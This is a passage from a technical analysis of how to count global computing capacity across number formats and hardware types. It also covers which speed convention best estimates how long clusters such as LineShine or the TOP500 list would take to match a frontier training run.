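This is because gaming GPUs and accelerators are built for different kinds of arithmetic. Games need a lot of FP32, so gaming cards have mostly FP32 circuits, and Nvidia's have almost no FP64. An RTX 5090 is 1.6 times as fast as an H100 in FP32 but only a fortieth as fast in FP64. Companies bought the H100 and the MI300X mainly for AI, but both chips also have strong FP64 units for scientific work, and there are enough of them that their total FP64 speed exceeds that of all server processors.

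The order of the rows also changes with the format. In FP32, gaming GPUs come first, with two and a half times the combined speed of all AI accelerators. AI accelerators come first in the other three formats. Server processors exceed gaming GPUs only in FP64, by a factor of three.

The 8-bit column depends on which formats it includes. It mixes INT8 and FP8, and gaming cards are much faster in INT8. If the column covered only FP8, with sums in FP32, the gaming GPUs would drop to 1.2e22 and the server processors, which would have to use longer formats, to 1.4e21. Accelerators would lose 11%, because the A100, Google's older chips and Huawei's chips would also have to use 16-bit formats. The share outside accelerators would then be 30%, nearly the same as in BF16. Even this overstates the gaming cards' share, since many older ones have no FP8 circuits.

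The FP64 total also depends on whether emulation is allowed. If each FP64 multiplication is emulated with 36 INT8 multiplications, the 200 million gaming cards could reach at most 6.7e20 FLOP/s on matrix multiplication, 14 times their native FP64 rate. They would move from last place to second, behind accelerators at about 1.0e21 FLOP/s, and the share of the total outside accelerators would rise to 45%.

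The three rows leave out laptops, phones and game consoles, so they understate the share of computing power outside accelerators. The size of the error also depends on the format. A hundred million laptops that just meet Microsoft's Copilot+ requirement would add 4.0e21 OP/s in INT8, more than all the server processors. The ordinary cores in those laptops, at the 0.77 trillion FLOP/s per laptop worked out earlier, would add only 7.7e19 FLOP/s in FP32.

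### Chips counted twice and chips not yet running

The table has no row for supercomputers because the accelerator row already includes most of their speed. According to You et al., El Capitan alone uses 44,500 of AMD's MI300A chips, about 39% of all the MI300As in the count.

Counting these machines twice would be a small mistake, since the HPL score of the whole TOP500 list is 3% of the FP64 total. If the round number for server processors doesn't already include LineShine and Fugaku, which have no accelerators, they would add about 0.5% to the FP64 total and 0.05% to the BF16 total.

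The server row overlaps with AI data centers because AI servers also contain CPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems have one Grace CPU for every two GPUs, so the 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs in the count could come with up to 1.3 million server processors. These belong in a world total, but a government interested in capacity outside AI data centers should exclude them, along with the CPUs in other AI servers. Epoch AI also rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-center GPU, down to zero and attributes the revenue to other chips, mainly the H100. Any L40s therefore appear in the total as a smaller number of much faster chips.

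The delay between sale and use is a larger problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if companies take one quarter to install new chips, and about 12 million if they take two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said installation took weeks. But Nvidia may book a sale before a data center receives the hardware, for example when it sells to a company that assembles servers, so the delay can be longer than the installation time.

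If only 60% of the accelerators are running, the share of BF16 speed outside accelerators rises from 29% to 41%. Gaming cards and servers also spend time in warehouses or drawers, but their stock grows slowly, so the newest devices make up a much smaller part of it.

The installation delay affects the 8-bit total more than the FP64 total, because the chips still waiting are the newest ones. Leaving out every accelerator sold after June 2025 lowers the 8-bit total by 30% but the FP64 total by only 9%. Retirement affects the FP64 total more. If every A100 and A800 in the count had already left service, the FP64 total would fall by 4% and the 8-bit total by 2%.

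### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters. The starting point is the BF16 column, where hardware other than accelerators has a peak of 7.3e21 FLOP/s, or 29% of the total.

| Assumption | Range tried | Speed outside accelerators | Highest ÷ lowest | Share outside accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, all four | FP64 to 8-bit | 1.9e20 to 2.7e22 | 146 | 27% to 73% |
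| Format, without FP64 | FP32 to 8-bit | 3.3e21 to 2.7e22 | 8 | 29% to 73% |
| Utilization outside accelerators | 5% to 35% | 3.7e20 to 2.6e21 | 7 | 6% to 29% |
| Number of gaming GPUs | 100 to 400 million | 4.3e21 to 1.3e22 | 3 | 19% to 43% |
| Server processors with matrix units | none to half | 6.2e21 to 9.0e21 | 1.4 | 26% to 33% |
| Number of server processors | 50 to 200 million | 6.7e21 to 8.7e21 | 1.3 | 27% to 33% |
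| Accelerators in operation | 60% to 100% | 7.3e21 | 1 | 29% to 41% |

In the utilization row, accelerators stay at 35% of their BF16 peak.

Format matters most by far if FP64 is an option. Without FP64, format and utilization matter about equally, and both matter more than the number of devices. The speed outside accelerators is only four times as high if both stocks are doubled as it is if both are halved. Better sales data for gaming cards and servers would therefore narrow the estimate less than a few good measurements of how fast such hardware can train a language model. The 5% at the bottom of the utilization range is a guess, and nothing published rules out a lower figure for hardware with slow connections.

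The average speed of a gaming card is as uncertain as the number of cards, and it affects the total in the same way. A reader who thinks the average card is half as fast can therefore use the lower end of the range for 100 million cards.

The BF16 speed of the server processor row depends more on how many processors have matrix units than on how many there are in total. Ten million processors of the older type add 2.6e19 FLOP/s in BF16, while ten million with matrix units add 5.7e20, or 22 times as much. The base case assumes that a fifth of the processors have matrix units, and that fifth supplies 85% of the row's BF16 speed. As owners replace old servers, the row's BF16 speed could therefore grow several-fold even if the number of processors stayed the same, while its FP64 speed would hardly change.

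The ranking of the rows is fairly stable when the assumed number of gaming GPUs changes. Accelerators stay first in BF16 even with 400 million gaming GPUs, and gaming GPUs stay first in FP32 even if there are only 100 million. At 8 bits, gaming GPUs could overtake accelerators, because 400 million of them would reach 4.8e22 OP/s, a third more than the accelerators in the count.

The accelerator row also has errors, though smaller ones. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual figures span about a factor of two. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers would raise the 8-bit total by about 5% and lower the FP64 total by 2%, because his count has fewer Hopper chips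 and more Blackwell chips.

### How fast the total grows in each format

Epoch AI's count also gives growth by format. Between the end of September 2024 and the end of September 2025, the last full year that it covers for every maker, the stock of accelerators grew like this:

| Format | September 2024 | September 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 2.6e20 | 4.9e20 | 1.9 |
| FP32 | 4.0e20 | 1.1e21 | 2.7 |
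| BF16 | 5.0e21 | 1.6e22 | 3.3 |
| 8-bit | 9.8e21 | 3.3e22 | 3.3 |
| FP4, or 8-bit on chips without it | 9.8e21 | 4.8e22 | 4.9 |

The same purchases nearly doubled the stock measured in FP64 and increased it almost fivefold in FP4. The stock grew at the same rate in BF16 and at 8 bits, much as Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers. The FP4 row starts at the 8-bit figure because no chip in the count had FP4 circuits in September 2024. Part of the FP4 growth is therefore a one-time gain from a new format, and similar gains will follow only if Nvidia and its competitors keep adding FP4 speed or move to even shorter numbers.

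Sales in a single quarter show the split more clearly, because they don't include chips from earlier years. In the third quarter of 2025, companies bought accelerators with 2.9 times as much 8-bit speed as in the same quarter of 2024 but half as much FP64 speed. Buyers had largely switched from the H100 to chips with weaker FP64 units or none. Treating H100-equivalents as H100s would overstate the FP64 speed of that quarter's chips by a factor of seven, so the error for the whole stock will keep growing.

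The FP64 stock could eventually shrink as older chips are retired. The 790,000 H100s and H200s sold in the third quarter of 2024 have a combined FP64 peak of 5.3e19 FLOP/s. All the accelerators sold in the third quarter of 2025 total 3.7e19 FLOP/s, too little to replace them.

A million H100-equivalents is the same amount of 8-bit speed whichever chip supplies it, but the FP64 speed that comes with it varies enormously:

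| Chip | Chips needed for a million H100-equivalents | FP64 peak, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000,000 | 6.7e19 |
| Nvidia B200 | 396,000 | 1.6e19 |
| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary) | 113,000 | 3.7e18 |
| Nvidia B300 | 396,000 | 5.5e17 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1,080,000 | 0 |

Recent growth has come mostly from the bottom of this table. By January 2026, the B300 made up most of the AI capacity Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Those TPUs added 4.0e21 OP/s to the 8-bit total and nothing to the FP64 total. Rubin has far more FP64 speed per chip than the B300, but Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

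The share outside accelerators is falling in the short formats for the same reason. According to Epoch AI, the accelerator capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Even at the slower pace, accelerators quickly outgrow the other rows. If the accelerator stock reached about 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and the other two rows stayed the same, the share outside accelerators would have fallen from 29% to 18% in BF16 and from 43% to 29% at 8 bits. In FP64 it would have fallen only from 27% to about 24%, assuming each quarter's accelerator sales kept adding as much FP64 speed as in the third quarter of 2025.

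## Which convention fits a comparison with a frontier training run

To find out how long some hardware would need for a training run, one divides the size of the run by a speed:

$$T = \frac{C}{R}$$

Dividing the run's compute $C$, in FLOP, by the hardware's speed $R$, in FLOP/s, gives a time. This is a real running time only if $R$ counts the operations that make up $C$, at a speed the hardware can sustain. For the reference run of 5e26 FLOP, LineShine's various speeds give times from 144 days to 720 years.

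### The argument for achieved model FLOP

The case for one particular speed rests on three premises:

1. The published compute of a training run counts model FLOP, and each operation counts as one in any number format.
2. Other hardware can match the run only by performing that many model FLOP in a format that trains the model successfully.
3. A developer will choose whichever of these formats gives the highest sustained speed on the available chips.

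If all three hold, the right speed is the achieved rate in the best usable format of each chip:

$$R = \sum_i N_i \times \max_f \left(P_{i,f} \times u_{i,f}\right)$$

Here $f$ covers only formats that can train the model, and $u_{i,f}$ is the share of peak speed that chip $i$ reaches in training, not counting repeated work. The best published speed for a GB300 is 1,060 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, so the reference run would take about 5.5 million GB300-days. Meta's H100s each sustained 400 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, and at that speed the run would take 14.5 million H100-days.

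Counting operations in every format equally is a widely shared convention. Epoch AI, whose estimate for Grok 4 supplies the reference run, applies no multiplier for format. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends equal counting and also recommends leaving out recomputed activations. The Forum's reason for equal counting is that the number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities. That is doubtful for FP4, where an operation seems to be worth only 0.7 to 0.85 of a BF16 one, but the first premise requires only that the operations be counted correctly.

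The Frontier Model Forum also excludes versions and branches that the developer discards, so a published figure is smaller than the computing a developer needs to arrive at the model. A group that starts from nothing on uncounted hardware would need computing for its own failed attempts too. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring normalization. Attention can be too large to ignore, since it makes up about 11% of DeepSeek-V3's operations even if one counts only the necessary half.

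The second premise is the hardest to apply, because whether a format can train a model depends on the model's size and the training method. A workable test is whether a developer has published a successful run of a large language model in that format. BF16 passes easily, since Llama 3.1's run was 13 times smaller than the reference run. FP8 also passes, because DeepSeek-V3 was trained in it with a run about 150 times smaller than the reference, and developers have used it widely since. The best public FP4 run is 700 times smaller, and INT8 has no comparable run. Counting FP8 therefore involves some extrapolation, and counting FP4 or INT8 involves a lot.

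Epoch AI follows a similar rule when it studies the hardware behind frontier models. It uses each chip's speed in the format the developer used for training, or in the most likely format if the developer didn't disclose it.

### HPL results

The main advantage of an HPL score is that it is measured. The whole machine works on one problem, so slow links and poor software lower the score. The scores are public, but they can't quite be called audited, because operators run the test themselves and, as Pilz and colleagues note, submit results voluntarily. Still, no other convention has hundreds of measured results.

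The trouble is that HPL measures FP64 speed, which bears no fixed relation to training speed. These figures are in trillions of FLOP/s per chip:

| Chip | HPL | Language-model training | Training ÷ HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 36 | 84 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GH200 (Alps) | 42 | 290 | 7 |
| Nvidia H100 (HPL on Eagle, training of Llama 3) | 39 | 400 | 10 |
| Nvidia GB300 | at most 1.4, its FP64 peak | 1,060 | at least 750 |

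The MI250X figure comes from the short AxoNN speed test, and the GB300 figure from Nvidia's own test. Even if both were off by half, no single factor could convert HPL scores into training speeds. Using HPL scores directly as training speeds would underestimate Frontier by a factor of two and a cluster of GB300s by a factor of hundreds.

### BF16 peak

Peak BF16 speed is more stable than peak speed in other formats. Between the B200 and the B300, Nvidia cut FP64 and INT8 speed and raised FP4 speed, but kept BF16 speed the same. Nearly all AI chips of the past few years support a 16-bit format, so a 16-bit series can run unbroken from 2019 to the present.

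The BF16 peak also predicts training speed surprisingly well. In steady operation, Beam's main training reached 19% of that peak and the models in *Deep Ignorance* reached 56%. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Apertus, the AxoNN tests and Nvidia's GB300 test all fall between these values, although DeepSeek and Nvidia worked mostly in FP8. Multiplying the BF16 peak by 35% therefore comes within a factor of two of all these results. Without a measurement for a GPU cluster, it is hard to make a better estimate. There is no comparable set of results for CPUs.

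Using a BF16 peak without the 35% factor makes a run look two to five times faster than it would be. The factor may also be inaccurate for Rubin, whose FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak. At 35% of BF16 peak, a Rubin chip would sustain 1,400 trillion FLOP/s. If it reached 21% of its FP8 peak, like the GB300, it would sustain about 3,700 trillion. Nobody has published results from a large Rubin run that would show which estimate is closer.

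### 8-bit peak

The 8-bit peak fits current hardware, and developers increasingly train in FP8. Epoch AI uses this peak to compare chips, which works well for AI accelerators. Meta's H100s sustained 400 trillion FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, and Nvidia's GB300s sustained 419 trillion. H100-equivalents therefore track useful speed across two generations of chips, at least when the software is good.

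The 8-bit peak works much less well for hardware outside AI accelerators. An 8-bit column usually lists the faster of FP8 and INT8. For CPUs and gaming GPUs that is INT8, and nobody has trained a frontier model in INT8. In the recalculated world total, hardware outside accelerators has 43% of the 8-bit peak but only about 25% of the estimated training speed. A government worried about this hardware would overestimate its importance for training if it used the 8-bit share.

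Restricting the column to FP8 removes most of this bias. The level is still too high, because DeepSeek-V3 and Nvidia's test reached only 19% and 21% of their FP8 peaks.

### TPP

Total processing performance (TPP) has the advantage that nobody has to choose a format. US law already uses it, so officials and chipmakers know how to calculate it. Dividing a chip's TPP by 16 converts it to a speed in 16-bit operations, which for an H100 or a fourth-generation Xeon equals the BF16 peak.

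TPP uses a chip's highest score in any format, even if that format can't train a model. For LineShine's LX2, the RTX 5090 and the third-generation Xeon, dividing TPP by 16 gives twice the 16-bit speed usable for training. For the B300, it gives 1.5 times the BF16 peak, because the chip's highest score is in FP4. TPP is therefore better suited to export rules than to calculating how long a training run would take.

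### Objections to using achieved rates

Achieved rates depend on software, which improves over time. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100, despite having a higher peak rate. LineShine is an extreme case where, according to Dongarra, new software made attention run 13.6 times as fast on average as the best earlier versions, while plain matrix multiplication gained only 11–75% over the vendor's library. An achieved rate measured before such an improvement would have been far too low a year later.

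This is a reason to date an achieved rate and give it as a range, but not to replace it with the peak, which is the most that better software could reach. A run at 40% of BF16 peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast in BF16, and no published large run comes close to the peak.

A more practical worry is that peaks are much easier to verify. An inspector can count chips and read a data sheet, but can't easily check a claimed utilization. A developer might even report a low one to make its cluster look harmless. Here the two measures can share the work. The negotiators decide what achieved speed worries them, and then convert it into a peak that inspectors can check:

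$$\text{peak limit} = \frac{C}{T \times u}$$

Finishing the reference run in 90 days takes 6.4e19 FLOP/s. In BF16, that requires 186,000 H100s at 35% utilization, but only 116,000 at the 56% in *Deep Ignorance*. An agreement meant to rule out such a run should use the higher utilization, because too low a value would allow a cluster that could complete it. The 56% comes from just 128 chips, so it leaves some margin for a large run.

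Peak speed is a poor basis for estimating how much compute a past run used. The Frontier Model Forum describes a hardware method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed, and suggests it mainly for first assessments. Since large runs typically reach 30–50% of peak, this method gives two to three times the true figure. That is far outside the 30% margin in the EU guidelines, as reported by PPC Land.

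FP4 could become the best usable format within a year or two. The formula can account for this without a new convention if it discounts each FP4 operation for the extra compute that FP4 needs to reach the same loss. If an FP4 operation counts as 0.7 to 0.85 of an FP8 operation, a GB300 would have to sustain about 1,250 to 1,510 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 to beat the 1,060 trillion it has reached in FP8. This is only 8–10% of its FP4 peak, so FP4 would probably be faster even after the discount if the training methods worked at full scale. LineShine and most older hardware would gain nothing, so their share of the world's training capacity would fall.

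The last objection, that adding up chips ignores memory, networks and ownership, is correct and applies to every convention. ITPro reports an Epoch AI count from November 2026 of 15.8 million H100-equivalents in the largest known AI data centers. At 35% of BF16 peak, they would finish the reference run in about 25 hours, but they are spread over 96 sites with different owners, and most are busy with other work. The two largest sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have 2.1 million H100-equivalents. They would need eight days, and the companies that control them would have to agree to cooperate.

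A sum of this kind is an upper bound on the computing power that could train one model. The gap between this bound and the real capacity depends on the hardware. In a data center, a weak network is not much of a long-term obstacle. Pilz and colleagues estimate that replacing it costs roughly 10–20% as much as the whole system, and they note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models across several campuses. Nothing suggests that millions of gaming GPUs in private homes could come close to the bound.

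### LineShine as a test case

Dividing 5e26 FLOP by LineShine's speeds gives these times. The last column compares each one with the estimate at 35% of FP16 peak.

| Speed used | EFLOP/s (EOP/s for INT8) | Time for the reference run | Compared with 35% of FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 peak | 40.2 | 144 days | 10 times shorter |
| TPP ÷ 16 | 21.8 | 265 days | 5.7 times shorter |
| FP16 peak | 11 | 1.4 years | 2.9 times shorter |
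| HPL-MxP | 7.92 | 2.0 years | 2.1 times shorter |
| 35% of FP16 peak | 3.85 | 4.1 years | — |
| HPL | 2.198 | 7.2 years | 1.8 times longer |
| HPCG | 0.022 | 720 years | 175 times longer |

The 144 days are the most misleading of the short times because they assume, without support, that INT8 can train a frontier model and that LineShine could run at its full peak for five months. If INT8 training worked but reached only 20% of the INT8 peak, about what FP8 training reaches on GPUs, the run would take two years.

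The 720-year figure is wrong in the other direction because HPCG mostly measures memory speed. Training does far more arithmetic for each number a chip reads, since the chip multiplies the same block of parameters by thousands of tokens at once.

HPL's 7.2 years look reasonable only by coincidence. LineShine's HPL speed equals 20% of its FP16 peak, which is the utilization assumed for server processors in the world total. Fugaku's HPL speed is also about 20% of its 16-bit peak. On both machines, 16-bit arithmetic is only four times as fast as FP64, so 80% of the FP64 peak is the same speed as 20% of the 16-bit peak. Someone who checked HPL against these two machines might conclude that it works, and then be wrong by a factor of ten on H100s.

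HPL-MxP is the best of the measured speeds, since it uses 16-bit arithmetic and the whole machine, but it still overstates how fast some machines train models. Language-model training on Frontier ran at 28% of the HPL-MxP speed per chip, while weather-model training on Aurora ran at 88% of that machine's HPL-MxP score. At speeds in this range, LineShine would need 2.3 to 7.2 years to complete the frontier training run.

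How good is the 35%? No one has published a language-model training speed for LineShine, so it remains an assumption. There are some reasons to think that the hardware would allow it:

- Each LX2 can read about 4 trillion bytes a second and peaks at 241 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, so it needs only 60 operations per byte to stay at peak. Matrices about 180 numbers wide are enough, compared with about 780 on the accelerators in CNIS.
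- Each node has a network connection of 1.6 trillion bits a second, or 200 gigabytes. By DeepSeek's rule for mixture-of-experts models, a node at its FP16 peak needs 79. A GB300 at its BF16 peak needs 410 and has only 100 outside its rack.
- Dongarra reports that matrix-based versions of various programs can use more than 40% of the capacity of LineShine's matrix units, and that its applications keep 84% of their efficiency on average as they scale up. Multiplying the two gives 34%.

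The last of these is weaker than it looks, because the two percentages come from different programs, and neither was a language model. The network can also carry only about a fifth of what the nodes in one half of the machine could send to the other half, so the software would have to keep heavy exchanges among nearby nodes. The main doubt is the software, since developers have spent years tuning language-model training for GPUs and almost none of that work carries over to the LX2. A range of 20% to 35%, or roughly four to seven years, is a fairer answer than 4.1 years alone.

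### Why a time of several years needs care

Nobody would sensibly start a training run that takes four years. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the operator can finish earlier by waiting and then training with better methods. With a wait of $w$ years and a run that would take $T_0$ years today, the total time is

$$w + \frac{T_0}{3^{w}}$$

The total time spent waiting and training is lowest when the training run takes 1/ln 3, or 0.91, years. For LineShine at 35% of FP16 peak, the best plan is to wait 1.4 years and then train for 11 months, for a total of 2.3 years. The resulting model would be as capable as the one from the reference run but would take only 1.1e26 FLOP to train.

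This assumes that the operator learns of the better methods and that progress continues at the same pace, which an agreement to limit training might prevent. The calculation still shows that an estimated time below about 11 months is close to a real schedule. An estimate of several years means that the hardware can't do the run now, but is little help in predicting when it could match the run's result.

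### The whole TOP500 list

At their combined HPL speed of 18.74 EFLOP/s, the machines on the June 2026 list would need 309 days for the reference run. At the total speed that Tom's Hardware reports for November, the run would take 296 days.

Both figures contain errors in opposite directions. They are too long because they use FP64 speeds for machines that are mostly much faster in 16 bits. The ten machines in TOP500's June table of HPL-MxP results provide 48% of the list's HPL total. Together they reach 69 EFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, which would finish the training run in 84 days. But if training on all ten ran at 28% of HPL-MxP speed, as it did on Frontier, the run would take about 300 days, roughly as long as the HPL total implies for all 500 machines.

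The figures are also too short, because the machines belong to many institutions and countries and have no fast links to one another, so they can't work on one model. The 309-day figure therefore doesn't measure their combined training speed or any computing power that an operator could use. A reader who saw only that figure might think that supercomputers were collectively just short of a frontier run.

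### Matching conventions to questions

| Question | Suitable convention | Result for LineShine or example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most this hardware could do? | Dense peak in the fastest format that can train, summed over all devices | 1.4 years for the reference run |
| What could it realistically do? | Achieved model FLOP in that format, as a range, for one cluster at a time | About 4 to 7 years |
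| How has capacity changed over time? | Dense 16-bit peak throughout, with FP8 alongside for recent years | Pilz and colleagues' growth rates |
| Does a training run exceed a legal limit? | Plain count of model FLOP in all formats, without repeated work | The reference run is 50 times the EU's 1e25 threshold |
| Does a cluster exceed a legal limit? | Dense peak in a format named in the rule, with the limit set from a high utilization | 116,000 H100s for the reference run in 90 days |

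For others to check an estimate and convert it to a different convention, it has to state:

- which devices it counts, on what date, and whether they are sold, installed or in use
- the number format, including whether "8-bit" means FP8, INT8 or the faster of the two
- whether the peak is dense or sparse, which precision it assumes for running sums, and whether it relies on emulation
- what it enters for chips that lack the format
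- whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two
- for achieved rates, the measurement or assumption behind the utilization, the peak it refers to, and whether it includes recomputation, attention and time lost to failures
- the size of the training run in the comparison, with its uncertainty
- how much of the total one owner could put to work on a single model
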